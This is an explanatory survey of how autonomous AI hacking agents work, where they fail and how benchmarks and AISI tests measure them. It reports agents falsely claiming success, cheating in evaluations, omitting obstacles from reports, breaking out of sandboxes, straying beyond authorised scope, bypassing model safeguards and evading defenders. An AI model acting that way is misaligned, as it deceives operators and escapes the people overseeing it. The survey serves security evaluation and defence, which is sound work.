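# Which limitations of AI hacking agents are fading with newer frontier models

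## How hacking agents work and where they were said to fail

A hacking agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses its next step towards a security objective, with little or no human help. Software makers and security firms use these agents to find flaws before criminals do, while governments and AI companies test them to learn how much of an attack an agent could carry out alone. Between 2023 and 2026, sceptics gave many reasons to doubt that agents could do much alone: they forgot what they had done, got stuck, reported successes they had not achieved, and attacked so noisily that a competent defender would notice. As models have improved, agents have quickly become better at completing long technical tasks, but the evidence on their stealth and judgment is thinner and mixed.

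AI models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT). The figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models (the most capable of their day). A year later, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI had watched two OpenAI models take control of a hardened, simulated company network. The network had automated protection, but no security team responded to the intrusion, so the result is a poor guide to how the models would fare against an active defence, meaning people or software that watch a network and respond during an attack.

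### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The agent usually works through a command-line terminal with ordinary security software installed. The scaffold first gives the model the objective. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches the objective, gives up or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write over the whole attempt. A token is a word or a piece of one. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

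The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), an early public test of hacking agents, uses a simple scaffold that connects the model to a simulated terminal. The agent can page through long output or interrupt a running program, as a person would at a keyboard. In one format, the model reasons in plain text and the scaffold executes only what appears inside a marked block. Each challenge has a maximum number of turns. The scaffold resets the machines between attempts, so nothing carries over.

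Attempts have since become very long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AISI network took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a context window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a rival model from the same month. Some of the 73.1 million tokens may be the same text reread at each turn. Still, an agent that works for most of a day needs a way to keep its earlier findings, such as a file of notes or a running summary, and it can easily lose whatever those leave out. AISI also found that raising the cap on computation changes the measured capability of agents.

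### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals divide an attack into stages, most often using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. An intruder gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then gets into one machine (initial access), perhaps through a deceptive email or a flaw in a public-facing server. The intruder then arranges to keep access (persistence), seeks greater rights on the machine (privilege escalation) and looks for passwords or keys. With these, the intruder moves to other machines (lateral movement) to reach the data or controlling system they want. The attack ends with copying the data out (exfiltration) or doing damage (impact). Throughout, a careful intruder also tries to keep security tools and defenders from detecting or blocking the attack (evasion). Real intrusions skip some stages and return to earlier ones.

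Few tests cover the whole sequence. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses that breaking into an organisation's network is different from starting inside it, a distinction that headlines about AI tests tend to blur. He quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would still have to obtain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. An agent can therefore be very good at the middle of an intrusion without anyone having measured its skill at either of those tasks.

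### Puzzles, ranges and kinds of model

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag. In the early years, most of what testers knew about hacking agents came from CTFs, because they are cheap to run and can be marked by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark* consists of 15 such puzzles, each built around one ATT&CK technique. In one, the agent has to find a password in a very long record of past commands.

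A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can carry out a whole attack. In a brochure from SpecterOps (2026), a security company that builds ranges for AISI, the institute says these environments are significantly larger and more complex than traditional CTFs and require long-term reasoning and lateral movement. This is a testimonial in a sales document, so it may be overstated, but the difference in design is clear. A CTF can isolate one skill, while an agent on a range must also choose which skill to use at each step and deal with the results of its earlier actions.

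Designers of both kinds of test usually plant a route to the objective, so they know that one exists. This makes the test fair, but it also gives the agent help it wouldn't get on a real network. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI instead used a network that had no intentionally planted route and whose design had gone through a security review.

A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that turn out well), to work through a problem at length before it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024. It has since become the norm among frontier models, and TecAdmin notes that users of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn the reasoning off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American models are closed, but open-weight models are only modestly behind. AISI found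 in 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

### Ten claimed limitations

The criticisms of hacking agents from 2023 to 2026 reduce to ten.

1. Losing track of state: the agent forgets which machines, passwords or findings it already has.
2. Repeating failed approaches: it returns to the same dead end with small variations.
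3. False claims of success: it reports reaching an objective that it did not reach.
4. Trouble with interactive tools and unfamiliar systems: it stalls at programs that expect live input, or at software it has seldom met.
5. Failure to chain steps across machines: it manages single steps but cannot join them into an attack on a network.
6. Weak exploit development: it finds a flaw but cannot write working code to take advantage of it.
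7. Inability to find a route nobody planted: it succeeds only where a designer has left a path.
8. Inconsistency between runs: it completes a task once and fails at the same task the next time.
9. Being noisy: it acts in ways that defenders or security tools easily notice.
10. Poor judgment about scope: it touches systems or takes actions that nobody authorised.

These limitations overlap, and a score alone seldom shows which one caused a failure. An agent that forgets a password it found an hour earlier will look as if it could not chain steps across machines. One that cannot handle an interactive tool may retry the same command twenty times, and the results would show only that it ran out of turns. Small errors also compound over a long attack. To separate the causes, testers have to read transcripts of the runs or design tasks around a particular weakness. The security firm Irregular takes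 the second approach in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes end-to-end tests of whether a model can plan, adapt and recover from intermediate failures.

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* found that agents' performance was highly variable, but it stressed variation that followed subtle changes in the prompt and environment, not chance differences between identical runs. How much either kind of inconsistency matters depends on the attacker. An agent that succeeds one time in ten is good enough for someone with unlimited attempts, but not for someone who loses access after the first alarm.

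Noise and poor judgment about scope are hard to see in ordinary capability tests, because a recovered flag earns full marks no matter how much noise the agent made or what else it touched. A falsely claimed flag scores zero, so the score stays accurate, but it does not show how often the agent would have misled an operator who had no answer key. Testers therefore need to measure these problems separately. Irregular scores evasion as a separate domain, and AISI has looked specifically for cheating, which it found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

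There is less reason to expect steady improvement here. OpenAI's evaluations found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing a success, but the newer models still did worse than the older one. OpenAI also cautions, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

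### The models compared

Ten models recur in the evidence, in this order of release.

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 (selected organisations only) |
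| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 |

Six of the ten models in the table were released in 2026, so claims about agents' limitations quickly become outdated. When the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark* came out in October 2024, the frontier models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and seven of the ten had not yet been released.

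The dates for OpenAI's spring and summer releases come from *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a survey of the year's models in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Mythos Preview never had a general release. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 2026. For the same month, TecAdmin also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three of Google's Gemini 4 models, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. The notable one for security work is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

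Several tests compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which may differ in product tier as well as generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. The GPT-5.6 line had a Sol model but no Astra.

### Tests without safeguards

Most capability tests are run without the safeguards that apply to public users. These safeguards restrict the model and are separate from any defences on the network under attack. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI described training it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, adding monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and initially limiting advanced security work to a group of testers.

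Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes Fable as available to everyone, with safeguards, and Mythos as available to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos. When a Fable user asks for an exploit or for help with penetration testing (a trial attack to find weaknesses), an automated filter blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable.

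Testing a model with its safety filters on can hide its hacking skill. In the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, OpenAI's o1 models completed few challenges because of what the designers called aggressive safety filtering. Taken as a measure of skill, that result would have made OpenAI's newest models at the time look weak. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for its tests of the Astra models, and states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

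Scores from such tests overstate what an ordinary subscriber could do with the same model. They better indicate what a vetted customer or an attacker who bypasses the safeguards could do. Attackers could realistically manage this, since DSIT reported that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, although the time AISI's testers needed to find a general one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing.

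The scores also do not mark an upper limit on capability. AISI pointed out, according to Help Net Security's summary, that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve its results. The missing safeguards also make it harder to assess an agent's judgment about scope. OpenAI says it trained Astra to respect safety restrictions, so depending on which protections the testers removed, an agent in a capability test may stray out of scope more readily than the public version.

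## Why long attacks fail: errors, recovery and detection

An agent that is good at every part of an attack can still fail to complete the whole attack. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarises the failures that the International AI Safety Report 2026 took from published research: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Few people dispute that the agents of 2025 failed in these ways, but there is disagreement about why, and therefore about how long these failures will last.

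The engineering view is that better models, memory and budgets will make agents reliable. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which uses data up to November 2025, names three weak points: planning over thousands of interactions, remembering the state of the network, and changing course after a failure. The firm thinks the main obstacles lie in how people connect models to tools and workflows, and is wary of assuming they will last. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) extends the view to stealth. It lists evading the security software on a target's machines among the skills already becoming automated, and says the best human hackers have an edge only "for now". The research organisation RAND offers some support, though on skill rather than stealth. An earlier RAND study found no statistically significant benefit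 from AI help, but *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the agents of April 2026 make offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available.

On the adversarial view, judgment and stealth are a different kind of limitation, because they depend on defenders the agent cannot see and because some mistakes cannot be undone. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, expects that high-impact attacks will still need human judgment, since defenders keep changing their controls. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that defenders can plant decoy machines and false credentials, and that an agent cannot tell a real weakness from a trap. They count such deception among the barriers that better tooling and prompting will not remove.

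The security researcher Sean Heelan explains most clearly why mistakes matter so much. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he separates tasks by whether an agent can search for a solution offline. His agents wrote more than 40 working exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and they could test each attempt on their own machine and throw away the failures. An agent moving through a company's network has to do some of its searching inside the network, where one wrong action can get it thrown out for good. Heelan still thinks that if models can automate programming and the running of servers, it would be odd for these tasks to prove impossible.

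### How small errors compound

Suppose an attack takes *n* steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error is fatal. The agent then completes the attack with probability *p*^*n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to show that the longest task an agent completes with probability *s* has ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The table applies both formulas.

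| Success per step | Completion of 32 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | about 7 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

The engineering view rests mainly on the last two rows. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete attacks ten times as long. A model that looks only slightly better on short puzzles may therefore be much better at long attacks.

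Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same model with time in place of steps. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and Ord inferred that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

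### Recovery

If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the agent can retry each failed step once, with the retry independent of the first attempt, both attempts fail only 1% of the time. Success per step therefore rises to 99%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3.4% to 72.5%, even though the agent is no more skilled at any single attempt.

A retry only helps if the agent notices that it failed. If it wrongly believes that half of its failed steps succeeded, completion falls from 72.5% to 16%. False claims of success therefore stop the agent from correcting itself during the attack, as well as misleading whoever reads the final report.

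There is evidence that newer models recover better from errors. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one markedly more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for information, and an unfamiliar network presents both problems.

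The retry calculation overstates how much retries help, because real steps are not equally hard. If an attack has 31 trivial steps and one that the agent completes 3.4% of the time, overall completion is again 3.4%, but one retry at the hard step raises it only to about 7%.

Retries are also not independent, since the same model tends to fail in the same way at the same obstacle. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of agents that attempted METR's tasks several times. In 83% of cases the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 77 failed attacks on simulated networks. A hundred extra turns rescued 14 of them, while the same number of turns rescued 31 when a second agent first diagnosed what had gone wrong.

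Success at one stage also helps predict success at the next. In the same work, the model Kimi-K3 broke into the first machine in 73.8% of runs and completed all three stages in 55.7%. If the stages were independent and each had a 73.8% success rate, it would have completed all three in about 40% of runs. The later stages may have been easier, or the runs that started well may have been on networks whose flaws the model already knew.

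A model's earlier errors can also lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to keep a running total as they received the words, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Larger models were no better, but reasoning models were largely unaffected. Adding numbers is very different from hacking, but in this case a change in training removed a weakness that increasing model size alone had not.

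Researchers do not yet know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and now thinks the risk of failure falls during a task (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). Zhao shows that such curves cannot settle the question, because the combined curve can appear to show declining risk even if each task has a constant risk. If some tasks are riskier than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the less risky ones. For these reasons, *p*^*n* is better as an illustration of how reliability matters than as a forecast of any particular attack.

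### What a second attempt costs

These calculations leave out the defender. Retries let the attacker recover from errors, but they also give the defender more chances to detect the attack. Suppose each action carries a 2% chance that someone notices and shuts the attack down. The defender would then catch the intruder 48% of the time over 32 actions, and 73% of the time over 64 actions, which is two for every step.

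At 90% success per attempt, an agent that retries only after a failure would need about 35 actions instead of 64, which puts its chance of being detected at 51%. Allowing one retry per step raises the chance of finishing all 32 steps unnoticed from 1.8% to 36%. Even an agent that never made an error would still take 32 actions and finish unnoticed only 52% of the time, so a bigger budget cannot raise the chance above that. To do better, the agent has to take fewer or quieter actions. Cutting the risk of detection per action to 0.5% would raise the limit to 85%.

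Agents have trouble learning to act more quietly during an attack. A command that fails usually returns an error message, which the agent can use, but a command that sets off an alarm usually returns nothing unusual, and the first sign of trouble may be the loss of access. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that made 47 failed attempts to recover a password from its scrambled copy. The attempts wasted effort, but defenders could not see them because this kind of guessing takes place on the attacker's own machine. The same number of failed logins on a live server could set off an alarm.

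Several things would weaken this argument:

- **Speed.** Detection stops an attack only if someone acts on it in time. An agent that finishes within minutes may be gone before an analyst opens the alert.
- **Learning from probes.** The 2% need not stay fixed. An agent that begins with harmless actions and works out which security tools are running could make its later actions safer.
- **Absent defenders.** Many organisations have nobody watching. If that were true of half of all targets, 64 actions would lead to detection 36% of the time across all of them, not 73%.
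- **Plenty of targets.** The blogger bulutmf, in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, argues that attackers tolerate noise. An attacker with a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed at each of ten similar companies has a 99% chance of managing it at one or more, if the outcomes are independent. A spy who needs one particular company gets no such help.

The 2% risk of detection per action is an assumption, and at least one real attack does not fit it. SC Media's opinion piece *Why human speed defense has failed* describes an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which most of the roughly 17,000 actions achieved nothing but one path worked. At 2% per action, an intruder would almost certainly be noticed within the first 300 actions. Either the real risk per action was far lower, or noticing the attack did not stop it quickly. The company's own AI-assisted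 detection raised the first signals, so noisy activity still carried some risk of detection.

### Failures of tooling and failures of planning

The calculations treat every error alike, but some are much easier to fix than others. Deng and colleagues tried to sort them by running five openly available hacking agents on three sets of tests and classifying 200 transcripts of failed attempts. Two researchers classified the transcripts independently, then settled their disagreements.

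They put a failure down to tooling or knowledge if the agent had described the right approach but then issued a malformed command, lacked the tool or misread its output. These made up 42% of the total. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory, in which the agent had already used its tools successfully but lost its way:

| Planning failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting earlier findings, such as a password | 18% |
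| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Exploring too long, or otherwise misjudging when to act | 12% |
| Completing single stages but not joining them up | 12% |

The mix of failures depended on the length of the attack. On web puzzles of one to three steps, better tooling resolved 68% of failures. On a simulated company network that took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the agent's tools. Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to agents' inability to judge how hard a path is while they are on it. An agent doesn't know whether success is three steps away or thirty. The researchers consider this limitation largely independent of the underlying model.

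Their own results give reasons to doubt that last claim. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, all five agents improved on the web puzzles, from a range of 27–39% to a narrower one of 40–49%. They concluded that much of the older scaffolding had been making up for weaknesses that the newer model no longer had. Even on the company network, every agent took over one more machine than before, a small gain. They did not split the 200 transcripts by model, so the transcripts cannot show which kind of failure fades faster. They also concede that future models may resolve problems they call hard.

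Deng and colleagues built an agent with an external memory and a planner that estimates difficulty. It took over four of the network's five machines, while the same model with plain tools took over two. Because this gain came from engineering, the 58% should not be read as support for the adversarial view. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) goes further, matching each of five abilities that penetration-testing agents need with a component that supplies it, such as shared memory to retain context or replanning to recover from a dead end.

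Neither classification has a category for getting caught, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real engagements involve active defences their tests do not capture.

### What each view predicts

If the engineering view is right, forgetting, repetition, false claims, trouble with tools, broken chains and inconsistency should all shrink with each model generation, and stealth and respect for scope should then improve. Under the adversarial view, most of those problems should still shrink, but stealth and respect for scope should not improve as a result.

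| Measured over successive models | Engineering view | Adversarial view |
|---|---|---|
| Completing long attacks with nobody watching | Rises quickly | Rises quickly |
| Completing them against an active defence | Rises too, perhaps later | Rises slowly, then stalls |
| Risk of detection per action | Falls | Changes little against an alert defender |
| Effect of a larger token budget | Helps in both settings | Helps mainly when nobody is watching |
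| Actions outside the authorised scope | Become rarer | Do not reliably become rarer |

Rising scores are consistent with both views, whether or not the network is defended. Suppose a new model's success rate per step rises from 98% to 99% while its risk of detection stays at 2% per step. Without retries, its completion rate rises from 52% to 72.5% on an undefended network and from 27% to 38% on a defended one, even though it is no better at avoiding detection. It is more useful to track the gap between the two completion rates, which widens here from 25 points to about 35, and most useful to track the risk of detection per step.

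Deng and colleagues make a narrower, more testable prediction that planning failures should persist in newer models unless someone adds a planner and a memory. If a new model in a plain scaffold stops forgetting passwords and abandons dead ends sooner, they were wrong about the cause.

Heelan suggests watching for progress in automating the work of engineers who keep large online services running. Like attackers, these engineers work in live systems where a single action, such as deleting the main database, can cause a permanent loss. When he wrote, he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If firms start selling agents that do it with general-purpose models, he would take that as a sign that the same models can handle more of the work inside a hostile network.

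## Capture-the-flag scores and their ceiling

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks provide the longest record of hacking agents' improvement. Since 2023, the best models have gone from solving almost none of the harder puzzles in several suites to solving almost all of them. But CTFs can test only some of the ten claimed limitations, and many CTFs are now too easy to distinguish between the newest models.

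### How a CTF suite works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public suite of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. AI companies and outside testers went on to use it widely. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves from its finished form). Each task has a description, some starter files and a program that checks the answer. An agent scores 1 if it recovers the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

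In one task, the target is a website that asks for a one-time password at login. The agent receives a copy of the site's files, which reveal a username and password and contain a programming mistake that lets an attacker skip the one-time password. The flag in this copy is a dummy, so the agent has to carry out the attack on a running server to get the real one.

Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, although most attempts at the easier tasks succeeded.

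Because the agents could not solve many of the tasks, the researchers also broke each task into questions that earned partial credit. On the login task, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. It failed to name the file that contained the mistake, but the next question included its name. Partial credit helps show where an agent gets stuck, but the questions give away some of the solution.

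CTFs directly test two of the claimed limitations, weak exploit development and trouble with tools and unfamiliar systems. If testers repeat each task, they can also measure inconsistency between runs. Forgetting earlier findings and repeating failed approaches may lower the score, but the scaffold can cause both. For example, the Cybench agent's memory held only its original instructions and its last three exchanges with the computer, so it lost any earlier finding that the model didn't keep copying into its notes.

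Most CTFs cannot test whether an agent can chain steps across machines, find an attack route that nobody planted, or stay within scope. Zhang and colleagues included a working solution with every Cybench task to prove it was solvable.

Noise is a partial exception. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) used 50 unpublished CTFs, some of which required the agent to avoid detection by the kind of security software companies install on their machines. Passing these shows that an agent can get around a fixed obstacle, but not that it can evade an active defence.

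### AISI's scores by level

AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The apprentice figures below come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the expert figures come from its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Period | Level | Best models' success rate |
|---|---|---|
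| Late 2023 | Apprentice | under 9% |
| Early 2024 | Apprentice | just over 10% |
| 2025 | Apprentice | 50% |
| Before April 2025 | Expert | 0% |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Expert | 73% |

The jump at expert level is large, but AISI did not test every model under the same conditions. On the easier tasks, it gave models up to Claude Opus 4 ten attempts and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each expert task and up to 50 million tokens for each. The token budget matters because AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

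The larger budget probably explains only a small part of the increase. A model that cannot solve expert puzzles doesn't usually solve three-quarters of them when given more time. Before November 2025, according to AISI, many models stopped making progress early in a run, and running them longer mostly cost more money.

AISI has also changed how it describes the levels. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them at roughly one to three years. The scores are still comparable if only the description changed, but less so if AISI also moved tasks between levels.

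AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out soon after it. Six tasks in the suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

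The perfect score on the longest tasks is consistent with 73% on the expert ones, because a task can be long without needing rare expertise and AISI had received a newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview by the time of the perfect score. For the same reasons, the two figures should not go on the same trend line.

Open-weight models have since caught up with some closed models. On a 70-task subset of AISI's suite, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5. These were also the closest matches when AISI used the full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI asked again a few times.

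Public scores by level then become sparser. None of the posts AISI listed up to late October 2026 announces CTF scores for a closed model newer than GPT-5.5.

### Cybench and other public suites

Cybench went from a hard test to an easy one in under two years. The scores below come from Irregular, from the small benchmark tracker TakeOverBench, and from *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

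| Model date | Model | Cybench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Best available | 10% | Irregular |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 38% | TakeOverBench |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | TakeOverBench |
| November 2025 | Best available | 82% | Irregular |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 100% | *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* |

These figures come from different subsets of tasks and different numbers of attempts. The last one is a pass@30 score, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds. An agent with only a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would be credited with solving it 96% of the time, if the attempts were independent. An agent can therefore have a high pass@30 score and still show the inconsistency that critics complained about.

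Anthropic's result for Mythos Preview two months later leaves no such doubt. The company ran 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each, and the model solved every task every time, so inconsistency between runs was no longer a limitation, at least on this test. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer of much use for measuring the best models.

Other people's agents haven't always done so well. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity Challenge Solving on Cybench 33-challenge*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists several agents from May 2026, the best of which solved 15 of 33 tasks. A weaker model, active safeguards or a poor scaffold could each produce such a score. A benchmark is saturated once the best setups have mastered it, but many working agents may still fail it.

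Scores on OpenAI's set of professional CTFs are also close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko, though OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task.

Models have scored lower on NYU CTF Bench, a public suite of 200 tasks. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compared ten models on all 200, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 59%. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so this result is weak evidence of how 2026 models would score. Still, the suites did not all saturate at the same time. Cybench was nearly solved by then, even though its tasks came from professional competitions and the NYU tasks were written for students.

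### Contests against people

Live competitions avoid one weakness of public suites, because the puzzles are new to everyone. In March 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI agents and human teams. Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges, according to Anthropic, finishing 30th of 161 teams overall and fourth among the eight AI teams.

Claude was faster than that ranking suggests. The researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late, in a contest that rewarded speed. If it had started on time, it would have come 22nd, and first among the AI teams. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, and for about the first 17 minutes they would have kept pace with the fastest human team.

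No AI team solved the remaining challenge, but it was also the hardest for people, and only about 14% of human teams solved it. The failure is therefore weak evidence of a weakness specific to AI agents. It shows that the AI teams were less skilled than the best human teams, a gap that newer models were likely to close.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe the same contest from the organisers' side. The organisers opened it to outside AI developers and offered prize money because they expected a crowd to get more out of the models than one safety organisation could. AI teams placed in the top 5% of that contest and in the top 10% of Cyber Apocalypse, which had 8,000 teams. Petrov and Volkov count 400 teams in the first contest, while Anthropic counts 161, perhaps because the two counts treat inactive teams differently.

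Claude did worse in its other contests that year. At an event hosted by Airbnb in June 2025, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It then solved only two more in two days and dropped to 39th. At PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifying round, two of the hardest competitions, it solved no challenges, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF didn't solve any either.

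The Airbnb result fits AISI's account of older models, which gained little from extra time once they had solved what they could. All these contests took place before autumn 2025, so they are a useful record of the old limitation but poor evidence that it persists.

In a college cyber-defence competition, where teams protect a network from live attackers, one server played a text animation of an aquarium whenever someone logged in. The animation filled Claude's context window. The scaffold then summarised the contents for a fresh copy of the model, which lost track of the login attempt. This failure combines two of the ten limitations, losing track of state and trouble with interactive tools. A self-contained puzzle with one flag would be unlikely to reveal it.

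### The ceiling effect

Suppose a suite has 20 puzzles of five steps each, and a single error ends the attempt. Model A succeeds at 99% of steps and model B at 99.9%. A will solve 95% of the puzzles and B 99.5%, an average difference of less than one puzzle. A will get full marks more than a third of the time. But on an attack of 200 steps, A will succeed 13% of the time and B 82%.

This is a ceiling effect. The puzzles are too easy to measure how much better B is, and further improvement can raise its score by at most half a percentage point.

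Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra on its Atomic Challenges, a suite of 22 well-defined tasks. It reports that average success rose from 94% to 100% on tasks that involve attacking simulated networks, and from 85% to 100% on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws. Because both scores reached 100%, the suite could not have recorded larger gains. On FrontierCyber, a much harder suite that uses real software and hardware, the number of solved challenges rose from 34 to 86 out of 226.

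GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once. The two it never solved must be in the third group, evasion, because it had a perfect average in network attack and in exploitation. A single score for the whole suite would have made the model look close to solving everything, without showing that both complete failures were in evasion.

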